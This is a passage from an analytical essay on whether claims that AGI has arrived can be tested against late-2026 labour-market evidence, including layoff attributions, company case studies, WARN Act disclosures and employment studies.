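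Research cited by Narayanan and Kapoor finds that AI affects employment through "slower hiring rather than increased separations". Companies have reasons to avoid layoffs. They have to pay severance, the remaining staff become demoralised, and departing employees take with them the knowledge needed to use AI well. A company that has misjudged the technology must also recruit again. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford University, reports that human resources executives see the effects of AI more in merged roles and avoided hiring than in layoffs.

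A company can shrink quickly without layoffs if it stops hiring. If 15% of its staff leave each year and it replaces none of them, 61% remain after three years (0.85³), a cut of almost 40%. A fair test would therefore have to count hiring as well as layoffs, although a company whose competitors had already switched to much cheaper AI might not be able to wait three years.

### The dispute over diffusion lag

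Diffusion lag is the time between when a technology can do a job and when employers widely use it for that job. People have disagreed for decades about how much AI's effects on work would differ from those of earlier technologies. *Artificial Intelligence, Employment, and Income* (Nilsson, 1984) described one group that thought they would not differ much.

*AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) makes the best-known modern case for a long lag. In it, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will take decades to transform the economy. Better methods don't help anyone until companies turn them into useful products. Customers then have to learn to use the products, organisations have to change their routines, and governments sometimes have to change the law. Electricity, computers and the internet all took decades to go through these stages.

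Regulation and liability can block adoption however capable the AI is. For example, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an AI cannot do all of a medical researcher's job, because society will not let it run large experiments on patients by itself. Even where the law permits adoption, companies are slow to reorganise. Nadella told Patel that the real obstacle was changing how people work. He recalled that multinational companies once prepared forecasts by circulating faxes and memos. Spreadsheets did not help until companies stopped working that way.

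The newsletter AI as Normal Technology warns against confusing access to AI with use of it. Almost a year after ChatGPT began offering models that reason before they answer, fewer than 1% of its users chose one on a given day.

If they are right, an AGI claim could be true for years before it had much effect on employment. Narayanan (2026) says in *What will be left for us to work on?* that no milestone a company reaches in the laboratory will "suddenly put us all out of work", though he allows for a future break with the past, for instance if AI starts to improve itself. He and Kapoor are still critical of AGI claims. They think outperforming people at most work is a fact about the world rather than about an AI system, so it makes no sense to test for it in a laboratory. Nilsson would have disagreed, since he wanted to test the capability separately.

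In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) calls diffusion lag mostly "cope", a comforting story that hides what the models cannot do. Borrowing an argument from the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, he says that skilled immigrants start contributing to an economy almost immediately, without decades of reorganisation, because they can learn what each job requires, and that AGI should be able to do the same.

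Patel argues that AI workers should be easier to hire than people. They could read a company's messages and documents in minutes and share what they learned with every other copy. Hiring a person is risky because it is hard to predict who will be good, but an employer could start another copy of an AI that had already done the job well. If such workers existed, Patel says, companies would be spending trillions of dollars a year on them. He concludes that the models of 2025 were nowhere near as capable as human knowledge workers.

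The immigrant comparison works better for some jobs than for others. A surgeon who moves abroad usually needs a new licence before operating. An immigrant can also sign a contract and be held responsible for breaking it, which an AI cannot. Employers can run more copies of an AI only if they can get the chips. Patel also defines AGI more strictly than the Charter does, as AI that could completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs.

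But Patel seems to have the better argument about unregulated computer work. A client on a freelance website can buy a logo from an AI agent instead of a designer without reorganising anything. Yet agents failed at most projects of this kind on the Remote Labor Index, and models fell short of Epoch AI's standard for its employees even though no regulator was preventing their use. Lack of ability explains both results without any lag in adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation is much more plausible in medicine, law and other professions where somebody has to be licensed or liable.

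OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, does not seem to expect a very long lag between AGI and layoffs. In the Carnegie report, Tawil lists him among "the alarmed", who think AI will do many work tasks reliably within five to ten years and doubt that new jobs will appear fast enough. Anyone who shares that forecast and believes that AGI has arrived should expect large job losses fairly soon.

### Evidence that could separate the two explanations

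The absence of mass layoffs could mean that AI cannot yet do the work or that barriers are slowing its adoption, so it is not evidence for one explanation over the other. Better evidence would come from situations in which only one of these two factors changes.

| Observation | If the AI lacks ability | If adoption is slow |
|---|---|---|
| A much better model comes out | Existing customers use it far more within weeks | Use grows at about the old rate |
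| New companies start with no old routines | They need about as many people as their older rivals | They manage with far fewer |
| Two jobs involve similar tasks, but only one is heavily regulated | AI is equally rare in both | AI is common in the unregulated job |
| An employer gives AI full access and authority for six months | It does the job badly | It does the job well |

The six-month trial would be the most informative because it removes most of the barriers. It resembles Andrew Ng's proposed test but lasts long enough to show whether the AI learns the job. None of these comparisons is perfect. A new company may have few staff because it is small, and customers may use a new model more because it is cheaper.

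In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan and the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra identified another testable point. Narayanan expects AI to learn to handle unusual cases mostly by doing real tasks inside real organisations, which limits how fast it can spread. Cotra asked whether better models might instead apply what they had learned in fields with plenty of data to new settings. If a new model could do well in an unfamiliar office without special training there, the limit Narayanan describes would be much weaker. That result would also be fairly direct evidence of general ability.

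Patel prefers to measure AI's progress by spending, and in December 2025 he put AI companies' revenue at about one ten-thousandth of what it would be if their models were as capable as knowledge workers. Less than a year later, Anthropic alone had revenue running at roughly one six-hundredth of the value it assigns to knowledge work. Some customers have evidently adopted AI very quickly. But Patel expected revenue to reach hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030 without full automation of knowledge work, so rapid growth alone would not persuade him that AGI had arrived.

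### Layoffs without general ability

Mass layoffs would not prove that AGI exists, because a machine needs to do only one thing well to eliminate a job that consists mostly of that thing. Narayanan and Kapoor report that automation has completely eliminated only one of the 270 occupations in the 1950 US census, that of elevator operator. The controls that replaced those workers could only run elevators. Tractors have no intelligence, yet they and other farm machines eliminated a far larger share of jobs than any AI has.

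Technology can also eliminate jobs without doing the workers' tasks, by reducing demand for what they provide. Chegg, which sold homework help, laid off staff after students began asking chatbots instead. Telegraph operators' jobs disappeared because people stopped sending telegrams.

AI could cause large-scale layoffs while remaining fairly narrow. A system that handled routine customer calls but could not write a legal brief or plan a conference might still put many call-centre workers out of work. Berger (2026), in *Thoughts on AI’s Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, mentions two other ways AI could reduce employment without automating jobs. Uncertainty about AI may discourage employers from hiring, and investment may move toward industries that need a lot of equipment and few people.

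Berger, a labour economist, is reasonably confident that AI will not cause persistent mass unemployment. He imagines "a very long sequence of irregularly staggered occasionally-rapid transitions", spread over years and probably decades. An occupation might then shrink quickly while total employment barely changed, which would make total employment a poor guide to what AI could do.

### How much a quiet labour market should change someone's mind

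The likelihood ratio can put numbers on the waiting time. Someone might think there is a 30% chance that a company really has AGI, and decide in advance what would count as a wave of layoffs. Over three months, this person might put the probability of seeing *no* wave at 0.9 if the company's claim is true and 0.98 if it is false. The first probability is high because even a real AGI would rarely cause a wave so soon.

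The starting odds are 3 to 7, or about 0.43. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.98, or 0.92, so the new odds are about 0.39, and belief in the claim falls from 30% to 28%. Over three years, the person puts the probability of no wave of layoffs at 0.3 if the claim is true and 0.95 if it is false. If no wave comes in that time, belief falls from 30% to 12%.

All of these inputs are assumptions. Nobody has measured how often AGI causes layoffs within three years. People who disagree about how quickly AI would spread mostly disagree about the 0.3, and the table includes values that each side might choose.

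| Period with no layoff wave | Assumption | Probability if claim is true | Probability if claim is false | Belief, starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three months | Middle view | 0.9 | 0.98 | 28% |
| Three years | Middle view | 0.3 | 0.95 | 12% |
| Three years | Very slow diffusion | 0.9 | 0.95 | 29% |
| Three years | Very fast adoption | 0.05 | 0.95 | 2% |

Three years without mass layoffs would nearly rule out the AGI claim for someone who expects fast adoption, but would be almost no evidence against it for someone who expects very slow adoption. By early December 2026, only three months had passed since Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era. Even if there had been no AI layoffs in that time, someone who expects adoption at a moderate pace should barely change their view of the claim.

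A wave of layoffs within three years would be much stronger evidence on the same assumptions. Its probability would be 0.7 if the claim were true and 0.05 if it were false, so a wave would raise belief in the claim from 30% to 86%. But 0.05 allows only a small chance that narrow automation, or a recession that employers blame on AI, would cause the layoffs. If that chance were 0.3, a wave would raise belief from 30% to only 50%, while three years without one would still lower it to 16%.

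## Layoff announcements and the reasons employers give

*AI-related job cuts resurge in November* (Alexis, 2026) reports that American employers blamed AI for 20,992 of the job cuts they announced in November 2026, the highest monthly figure since May. If AI had taken over those jobs, the cuts would be some evidence that it can do ordinary paid work. But an employer can blame AI for a layoff without having any AI that does the work, a practice critics call AI washing. The announcement gives only the employer's stated reason, so it is worth comparing with what the company does afterwards.

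### How the count works

The figures come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a Chicago firm that employers hire to help laid-off staff find new jobs. Each month it totals the job cuts employers have announced, using state labour departments' data on mass layoffs, and sorts them by reason. It has tracked AI as a separate reason since 2023. The firm records the reasons employers give and does not measure what caused each cut, as Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) points out.

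| Period | All announced cuts | Cuts blamed on AI | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | 97,006 | 38,579 | 40% |
| October 2026 | 43,994 | 1,265 | 3% |
| November 2026 | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |
| January–November 2026 | 692,510 | 142,393 | 21% |
| January–November 2025 | 1,170,821 | 54,694 | 5% |

The May count of AI-attributed job cuts is the highest on record, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2026). By October the monthly count had fallen by 97%, with no comparable decline in the abilities of AI models. Employers attributed fewer than 9,000 cuts to AI in August, September and October combined, although OpenAI released Astra in the middle of that period. Large companies announce layoffs at irregular intervals, so the monthly count is a poor guide to what AI can do.

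Procter & Gamble, an Ohio-based maker of household goods, may account for most of the roughly 21,000 job cuts that employers attributed to AI in November. The company said that month that it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. It named AI among the reasons, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026). Blumenfeld's *Challenger Report* (2026) lists 16,807 cuts announced by consumer-products companies in November and 15,790 in Ohio, the most of any state. If 15,000 of the AI-attributed cuts were Procter & Gamble's, other employers blamed AI for only about 6,000.

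A cut planned for 2030 also shows little about what AI can do in 2026. Procter & Gamble presumably expects automation to improve by then, and much of the automation in factories and warehouses may be ordinary machinery. Some announced cuts may never happen, and CME Group (2026) cautions that the Challenger count does not separate near-term layoffs from later ones.

The share of announced job cuts that employers attributed to AI rose from 5% to 21% in a year, partly because employers announced far fewer cuts for other reasons. The government, for instance, announced 92% fewer cuts than in the same months of 2025. If the total number of cuts had stayed at its 2025 level, AI's share would have been 12%.

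Some employers may also have changed how they explain layoffs. Technology companies accounted for most of the cuts attributed to AI until November, but their total cuts rose by only about 25,000 from the previous year, while AI-attributed cuts across all industries rose by about 88,000. These totals are consistent with technology companies blaming AI for cuts they would once have called restructuring, but also with AI replacing more of their staff while their other reasons for layoffs became less common.

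American employers lay off or discharge roughly 1.7 million people in a typical month, according to government surveys. Even if AI caused all 142,393 job cuts blamed on it between January and November, they would be less than 1% of layoffs in that period. That is too few to be the wave of layoffs that some people expect AGI to cause.

### One million jobs against 200,000 layoffs

In a September 2026 article headlined "The jobs apocalypse is postponed", The Economist estimated that AI had created about one million American jobs since mid-2023, compared with about 200,000 layoffs attributed to it.

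SmarterArticles' *Mass AI Job Losses Have Not Arrived* (2026) explains that the two figures measure different things. The layoff figure counts cuts for which employers cited AI, and it is close to Challenger's total of about 185,000 from 2023 through July 2026. The figure for new jobs is an estimate based on employment trends in AI-related occupations and on hiring for infrastructure such as data centres. The Economist cautioned that not all of those jobs could be attributed to AI.

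Both figures are therefore uncertain, and their errors do not cancel out. The count of layoffs includes some that had other causes. It omits layoffs where the employer did not mention AI's role, and jobs that companies stopped filling. The count of new jobs includes some technical workers and builders who would have found similar work without an AI boom. The five-to-one ratio is reasonable evidence that AI has not yet destroyed jobs on a large scale, but very weak evidence of how capable AI is. Companies hire electricians to wire data centres because they expect to need more computing, whether or not the models running there amount to AGI.

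### Reasons to exaggerate and reasons to keep quiet

A chief executive who hired too many people has a reason to blame AI for the layoffs, because investors would much rather hear that the company is ahead of its competitors in using AI than that it misjudged demand. Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm that compiles the count, said in November 2025 that some industries were "correcting after the hiring boom of the pandemic", according to Bloomberg Government's *US Companies Announce Most October Job Cuts in Over 20 Years* (2025). He also mentioned AI, and an employer may have both reasons for the same cut.

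Companies that sell AI or software built on it have a further reason to attribute layoffs to AI, because doing so advertises their products. AI can also be a real reason for a layoff without replacing any of the workers, for instance if a company dismisses 1,000 people to pay for data centres.

Companies also have reasons to play down AI's role in layoffs, for example by saying that they are removing a layer of management. Employees who think they are training their replacements may not cooperate, and a company that admits to replacing people with software may face angry customers, unions and politicians.

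Employers can therefore blame AI for the same share of layoffs even if the share it causes is very different. Suppose AI causes 10% of layoffs and employers admit it in half of those cases. If they also falsely blame AI for 18% of the other layoffs, they will attribute about 21% of all layoffs to AI (5% + 16%), which is Challenger's figure for 2026. They would also attribute about 21% to AI if it caused 30% of layoffs, they admitted it in half of those cases, and they falsely blamed it for 8% of the rest (15% + 6%). Nobody can tell which case is closer to the truth without looking at individual companies.

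### Klarna

The Swedish payments company Klarna is the best-known employer to have changed course. In February 2024 it announced that an assistant built with OpenAI's technology had, in its first month, handled two-thirds of the company's customer-service chats and done the equivalent work of 700 full-time agents. Klarna's staff shrank from about 5,500 to 3,400 over two years, largely because it stopped replacing people who left.

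Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg in May 2025 that the company had paid too much attention to cost and ended up with lower quality. Klarna began recruiting people for customer service again but kept its AI assistant. This suggests that the AI of the time could handle many of the chats but could not replace the whole department to the company's satisfaction.

The share of chats an assistant handles is a poor measure of the share of work it does. Suppose two chats in three are simple and take an agent four minutes each, while the third is a complicated dispute that takes 16 minutes. An assistant that handles all the simple chats saves eight minutes out of every 24, so it does only a third of the work, and the remaining agents spend all their time on disputes.

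Klarna's experience is now old by AI standards, and a newer model might handle the disputes as well. But it is still a good reason to wait about a year before treating an announcement as a proven result.

### Block

In February 2026 Jack Dorsey, who runs the American payments company Block, said he was cutting its staff from more than 10,000 to just under 6,000. He argued that a much smaller team using the company's AI tools could do more and do it better. The share price rose sharply. Alexis lists Block with Snap and Atlassian among the big technology companies that cited AI for large cuts in 2026.

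But Block had fewer than 4,000 employees at the end of 2019 and more than 12,000 three years later. Even after the cut, it was considerably larger than before the pandemic, so earlier overhiring could explain much of the reduction without AI. The rise in the share price does not settle the question either, because investors may have been responding to the AI story or simply to the lower wage bill. Distinguishing between these explanations would require comparing Block with companies that made equally deep cuts but gave a different reason.

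Dorsey's prediction can at least be tested. If AI is doing the laid-off employees' work, Block should be able to keep releasing products and answering customers as well as before, for a year or more, without bringing in contractors. Even that would not prove that AI was doing the work. After Elon Musk bought Twitter in late 2022, he cut its staff by about 80%, and the site kept running with no AI agents to replace them. A software company can keep earning money from its existing products for quite a while, and some of its employees may not have been doing much necessary work.

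### Amazon

Amazon announced 14,000 corporate job cuts in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January 2026. In the memo announcing the first round, Amazon stressed how transformative AI was, and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, had told staff in the summer of 2025 that AI would shrink the corporate workforce over the next few years. But days after the October announcement, Jassy told investors that the cuts were about the company's culture, saying that rapid growth had left it with too many people and layers. He said the cuts were not really driven by money or, for the moment, by AI.

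Amazon did not cite automation on its layoff notices in New York State, according to HR Grapevine's *NYC labor data reveals zero cases of AI-driven layoffs* (2026). This is consistent with Jassy's explanation to investors. An observer could easily attribute the same layoffs to automation or to other causes, depending on whether they had read the memo or listened to the investor call.

Like Block, Amazon had grown rapidly during the pandemic. Its total workforce roughly doubled in two years, though most of those people worked in warehouses. Jassy's forecast of savings from AI may still come true, but it should not count as evidence that AI has already produced them.

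### Qantas and NAB

In November 2026 the Australian airline Qantas announced that it would cut 850 jobs and outsource the work to India, and said that AI would eventually replace those jobs. The economist John Quiggin (2026), in *Is the AI job apocalypse finally here?*, calls this a simple case of offshoring and asks why the airline would set up a new operation overseas if it was going to automate the jobs anyway.

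Qantas could still be sincere about its plans. If moving a job costs $40,000 and saves $50,000 a year, the move pays for itself in less than ten months, even if software takes over after two years. A contract with an outsourcing company may also be easier to end than 850 people's employment. But Quiggin is right about the layoffs themselves, because people in India will replace the Australian workers. If anything, the decision suggests that in November Qantas did not think AI was ready to do the work.

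National Australia Bank (NAB) announced large job losses at around the same time but denied that AI had played a part, and Quiggin believes the bank. NAB was announcing mass layoffs long before chatbots worked well. It has done so in most years since 2010, yet its total employment has stayed about the same, apparently because it hires new people as it dismisses those it no longer needs. Adding up the announced job losses would wrongly suggest that NAB had lost a large part of its workforce.

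Quiggin finds the design-software company Canva more vulnerable to AI, since anyone who wants a poster can now get one from a chatbot in seconds. Layoffs there would resemble those at the homework-help company Chegg, where AI reduced demand for the product rather than doing the employees' jobs.

### What employers put on official forms

Companies can say almost anything in a press release, so their notices to government are a useful comparison. Federal and state laws, known as WARN Acts, require employers to give notice of mass layoffs. In March 2025, New York's Department of Labor added a checkbox to its form asking whether "technological innovation or automation" had contributed to the layoffs. Employers that tick it must name the technology, according to National Law Review.

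Employers must answer the question, and New York's notice law covers fairly small layoffs. A layoff of 25 full-time employees can require notice if they make up at least a third of the staff at a site (Gutstein and Uddin, 2025, *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI Related Layoffs*). Employers must generally file the notice 90 days before the layoff.

In about the first year, more than 160 companies filed layoff notices, and none ticked the box for automation. They included Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, and both banks have talked about adopting AI. The result is more striking because the box covers *any* automation, including a new machine in a factory.

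National Law Review suggests that either AI was not contributing to mass layoffs in New York, or it was and employers did not report it. Chance is a third possible explanation. If 5% of companies that laid people off had been willing to cite automation on the form, the probability that none of 160 would do so is 0.03% (0.95¹⁶⁰). If the proportion was 1%, the probability is about 20%. Challenger's figure for most of that period was about 5%, but it measures the share of jobs, and a few big employers can account for many jobs. The share of companies may therefore have been lower, which would make chance somewhat more plausible than the 0.03% figure suggests.

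The blank forms also mostly predate the surge in AI-attributed layoffs that began in March 2026, so they do not show what employers would write now. The question is also vague. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) quotes Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, who thinks that until there is clear guidance on what counts, "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox". An employer that cuts jobs because it expects AI to take them over next year could honestly leave the box blank.

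Even with these limits, the forms are a reason to be more sceptical of the press releases. A better test would be to find every company that publicly blamed AI for a layoff in New York and check what it told the state.

Other states are starting to ask similar questions:

- California's governor signed SB 951 on September 30, 2026. It requires employers to disclose when AI or other automated technology causes a mass layoff, but leaves the penalties unchanged, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026). The state will publish a summary every quarter. KQED's *California Will Soon Require Employers to State It Plainly* (2026) gives January 1 as the starting date, whereas Giella gives July 2027.
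- In Connecticut, a law that took effect in October 2026 uses layoff notices to find out whether job cuts are connected to AI or other new technology.
- New York's legislature passed a bill in June 2026 that would make businesses with more than 50 employees report every year on how AI affects their hiring and practices, according to Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). In August its sponsors were still urging the governor to sign it, as New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026) records.

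The main proposal in Congress is the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced in 2025. Under the bill, businesses and federal agencies would have to tell the Department of Labor when they lay people off because of AI, and the information would go into a public report. Members of both parties introduced a version in the House in June 2026. The legislation is still pending in both chambers.

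An annual report could be more informative than a tick-box because it can cover the jobs a company decided not to fill. But it would still depend on the employer's opinion about why jobs were cut or left unfilled. Employers would find it harder to be vague if they had to state which tasks AI had taken over and which system now did them.

### What executives say in surveys

Executives can usually answer surveys anonymously, so they have less reason to impress investors or calm their staff. A 2026 working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta reports answers from nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than 90% said AI had not affected their company's employment over the previous three years, and 89% said it had not affected productivity, according to SmarterArticles. On average, they expected AI to reduce their companies' headcount by 0.7%.

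Those answers fit poorly with the idea that AI is already replacing people across the economy. They do not rule out large effects at a minority of companies, and most of the three years came before today's strongest models.

Thomas Davenport and Laks Srinivasan surveyed about 1,000 executives in December 2025 and described the results in Harvard Business Review. They distinguished job cuts that followed from AI a company was already using from cuts made in anticipation of what AI would do. About 21% of the executives reported large cuts in anticipation of AI, while only 2% reported large cuts because of AI their organisation was using.

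The two surveys may not conflict, although one found almost no effect on employment and the other found many cuts made in anticipation of AI. Different groups of executives answered different questions, and people who agree to answer a questionnaire about AI may work at companies that are unusually keen on it. An executive could also regard a layoff made in the hope of future savings as a business decision rather than an effect of AI.

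If Davenport and Srinivasan are even roughly right, most large "AI layoffs" in 2025 were bets that AI would be able to do the work of the people laid off. A company that makes this bet is taking a real risk, so it probably believes in the technology. But it can be wrong, as Klarna partly was. Many of these companies may also have got the idea from the same announcements by AI developers, in which case their layoffs would add almost no evidence to what the developers had already claimed.

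### When a layoff would be informative

Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour-data firm Lightcast, told Human Resources Director that workplace AI projects fail when companies start by asking what they can automate instead of which problem they want to solve. Her advice to managers is to define the problem and compare the results with the old way of working. Outsiders can ask for the same comparison after a layoff. The cut would be good evidence that AI can do the work if, a year or so later, all of the following were true:

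- The company still does the work. If it has closed the product or the office, nobody is doing the job, including AI.
- AI does it. The company can name the system and the tasks, and the remaining employees are not covering the gap by working longer hours.
- The quality has held up, judged by complaints, error rates or customers who leave, and preferably by someone other than the executive who ordered the cut.
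- The company has not rehired people for the work, moved it abroad or given it to contractors.

The Qantas layoffs fail the last condition because the company announced the offshoring together with the cuts. Klarna's assistant did take over part of the work, but the company found the quality too low and resumed recruiting people. Even a layoff that met all four conditions would be evidence about only one kind of job at one company.

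## Employment, productivity and interest-rate data

Government statistics do not depend on the reasons employers give for layoffs. If AI had replaced people on a large scale, fewer Americans would have jobs, or fewer would have the kinds of jobs AI can do. At the end of 2026, the national figures showed no such loss, although more detailed data suggest that young people are finding it harder to enter some occupations.

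American unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, after staying between 4.1% and 4.3% from March to October, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). Headlines such as PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) focused on a small fall in employment because economists had expected a gain of about 90,000 jobs. But the bureau's survey of employers cannot reliably detect a monthly change smaller than about 122,000 jobs, so a loss of 6,000 is indistinguishable from no change.

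Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, says unemployment fell because people left the labour force, which has shrunk by a million in a year. He quotes one economist who called the jobs report "awesomely strong" because almost everyone who wants a job has one. Job growth averaged 47,000 a month over the last three months. The economist Dean Baker says in Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026) that this is enough to keep unemployment steady when net immigration is close to zero. Slow job growth is weak evidence that AI is replacing people, since the country has fewer new workers to employ.

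### How large a job loss would show up

The Economist's count of about 200,000 layoffs attributed to AI since mid-2023 is a good test of what national data can detect. Those layoffs equal 0.12% of a labour force of about 170 million and average 5,600 a month over three years. Employers laid off 1.6 million people in September 2026 alone, according to *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026). At that rate, if AI caused every layoff attributed to it, it would account for about one layoff in 290.

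Most of those people would also have found other work. The number of extra unemployed people at any time is roughly the number laid off each month multiplied by the number of months each spends looking for a job. If the search takes six months, 5,600 layoffs a month keep about 33,000 people out of work and raise the unemployment rate by 0.02 percentage points, which is usually too little to change the published rate because the bureau rounds it to one decimal place.

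| Workers displaced over three years | Share of labour force | Extra layoffs a month | Increase on 1.6 million | Rise in unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 0.12% | 5,600 | 0.3% | 0.02 points |
| 2 million | 1.2% | 56,000 | 3% | 0.2 points |
| 5 million | 2.9% | 139,000 | 9% | 0.5 points |
| 10 million | 5.9% | 278,000 | 17% | 1 point |

Two million displaced workers would raise the unemployment rate by only as much as it varied between March and October. A rise of half a point within a year has nearly always accompanied a recession, so economists would notice five million displaced workers and could hardly miss ten million. Those numbers are about 25 to 50 times the layoffs attributed to AI so far. Even then, economists could not tell from the unemployment rate that AI was the cause.

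The estimates depend on how long people search for work and whether they keep searching. Some displaced workers would retire or stop looking, and they would not be counted in the unemployment rate. In October about six million Americans wanted a job but did not count as unemployed. Losses in one occupation would be easier to see, since 200,000 layoffs among two million bookkeepers would shrink the occupation by a tenth.

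National data can still rule out the strongest version of the AGI claim. If AI had already replaced the workers in a tenth of American jobs and those workers had not found other jobs, about 16 million more people would be out of work. The number of people out of work has not risen by anything close to that. Detecting a smaller effect requires data on particular occupations or individuals.

### The occupational mix

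The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, tracks the share of workers in each occupation. It measures change with a dissimilarity index:

index = ½ × the sum, over all occupations, of |share now − share at the start|

The index is the smallest share of workers who would have to switch occupations to restore the original mix. Suppose clerks fall from 50% to 46% of a workforce, while nurses rise from 30% to 31% and builders from 20% to 23%. The differences total 8 points, and the index is half of that, or 4%.

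The researchers compared the period since ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 with the years when computers and the internet were spreading. They found that the mix was changing only slightly faster than it had then, and that some of the change had begun before ChatGPT. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* describes the first 33 months as broadly stable. Later updates have had similar results. An analysis of data through March 2026 found no statistically significant fall in employment in the sectors most exposed to AI, according to Particle.news' *AI Is Remaking Work, Not Erasing It*. Another on October 14 found no clear effect on employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

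The index does not detect job losses spread evenly across all occupations, which is a particular problem when testing a claim about *general* AI. If AI eliminated 5% of the jobs in every occupation, each occupation's share of employment would stay the same and the index would be zero. The index works best for a technology that affects some occupations much more than others. Current AI does, because it is better at office work than at plumbing, but the index could still miss losses spread evenly across office jobs.

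### Danish records and Anthropic's research

For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in Denmark about their use of AI chatbots. The workers came from 11 occupations exposed to AI. Humlum and Vestergaard linked the answers to government records, which cover everyone's pay and hours in Denmark. They then compared how pay and hours had changed for people who used chatbots, or whose employers encouraged it, with the change for others in the same occupations.

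Chatbots saved users about 3% of their working time, but Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on earnings or hours and could rule out an average effect larger than 1%. Comparing people within an occupation is a strong design because a slump in software, for example, would affect programmers whether or not they used chatbots. The study's weakness is that its surveys took place in late 2023 and 2024, before AI agents could complete long pieces of work alone.

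In July 2026 Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, summarised 18 months of the company's research and wrote that he and his colleagues did not see a significant effect from AI on the American labour market. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*, reports that when McCrory compared unemployment across jobs, people whose jobs contain many tasks that customers automate with Claude had not done worse than people in less exposed jobs. McCrory did not expect AI to make unemployment noticeably higher within a year.

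This fits poorly with the forecast of his chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. That forecast runs until 2030 at the longest, so it has not failed yet. Anthropic has reasons both to exaggerate and to play down AI's effect on jobs, so it is hard to guess which way its interests would bias its research.

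McCrory also reported that Claude did not handle *all* the tasks of any job in O*NET, the Labor Department's catalogue of occupations. This is more relevant to AGI than the unemployment figures, but it reflects what people use Claude for. A model might be able to do tasks that nobody has given it, and many tasks in the catalogue are physical. The essay also came out before Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

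### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence that AI is already affecting employment comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms with more than 26 million American employees. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure, an estimate of how much of the work AI could do.

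Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by 11% in the two most exposed groups of jobs between November 2022 and June 2026, while it rose by 10% in the other three groups. If the exposed jobs had kept pace, employment in them would have been 110% of its starting level instead of 89%, a shortfall of 19% (1 − 0.89 ÷ 1.10). The shortfall was 15% in July 2025 by the same measure, so it has grown. Earlier versions of the study gave headline figures of 13% and 16%, but they used a different calculation, so comparing them with the 19% would exaggerate the growth.

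Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by 4%, compared with 6% overall. Companies were hiring fewer young people into exposed jobs, but those already in such jobs were not losing them more often, so most of the change would not appear in layoff announcements.

Two patterns suggest that AI contributed to the declines among young workers. They occurred mainly in occupations where people use Claude to do a task for them, and did not appear in the same way where people use it as an assistant. The declines were also steepest in the states where people use Claude most. But Brynjolfsson and his colleagues call their results descriptive and do not claim to have measured how much of the gap AI caused.

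The shortfall is large for the people affected but small nationally. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, and about 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups at the start, so the missing jobs amount to roughly 1% of total employment in the sample. Growth in less exposed jobs also offset most of the loss, so total employment in the age group fell by only 1.9%.

The pattern is much weaker in the government's American Community Survey. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations was about 13 points in the ADP data but only 2 points in the survey, with a margin of error that included zero. In professional, information and financial services the gaps are similar, at 23 and 21 points. The two sources differ mainly in education, health and public administration. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey may explain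 some of the discrepancy, but the ADP sample also overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations.

### The disagreement over entry-level hiring

*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no jump in recent graduates' unemployment in June, July and August 2026 compared with earlier summers, based on the government's household survey. One might expect a jump if companies are hiring fewer young people for jobs exposed to AI. Recent graduates' unemployment also had not risen significantly relative to that of older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but were not looking for one added nearly two percentage points to the graduates' rate, but this broader rate had not risen significantly either.

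Both results can be true. Someone who would once have become a junior programmer may now work in a café. The ADP study would record one fewer young worker in an exposed occupation, while the household survey would record an employed graduate. The studies differ in what they could detect in such a case:

| Source | What it measures | Would it show the graduate in the café? |
|---|---|---|
| Yale Budget Lab | Shares of workers in each occupation | Yes, but only as a tiny change |
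| Humlum and Vestergaard | Pay and hours of people in exposed jobs | No |
| Anthropic | Unemployment by exposure | No |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Young people's employment by occupation | Yes |
| Fairlie and Wu | Unemployment among recent graduates | No |

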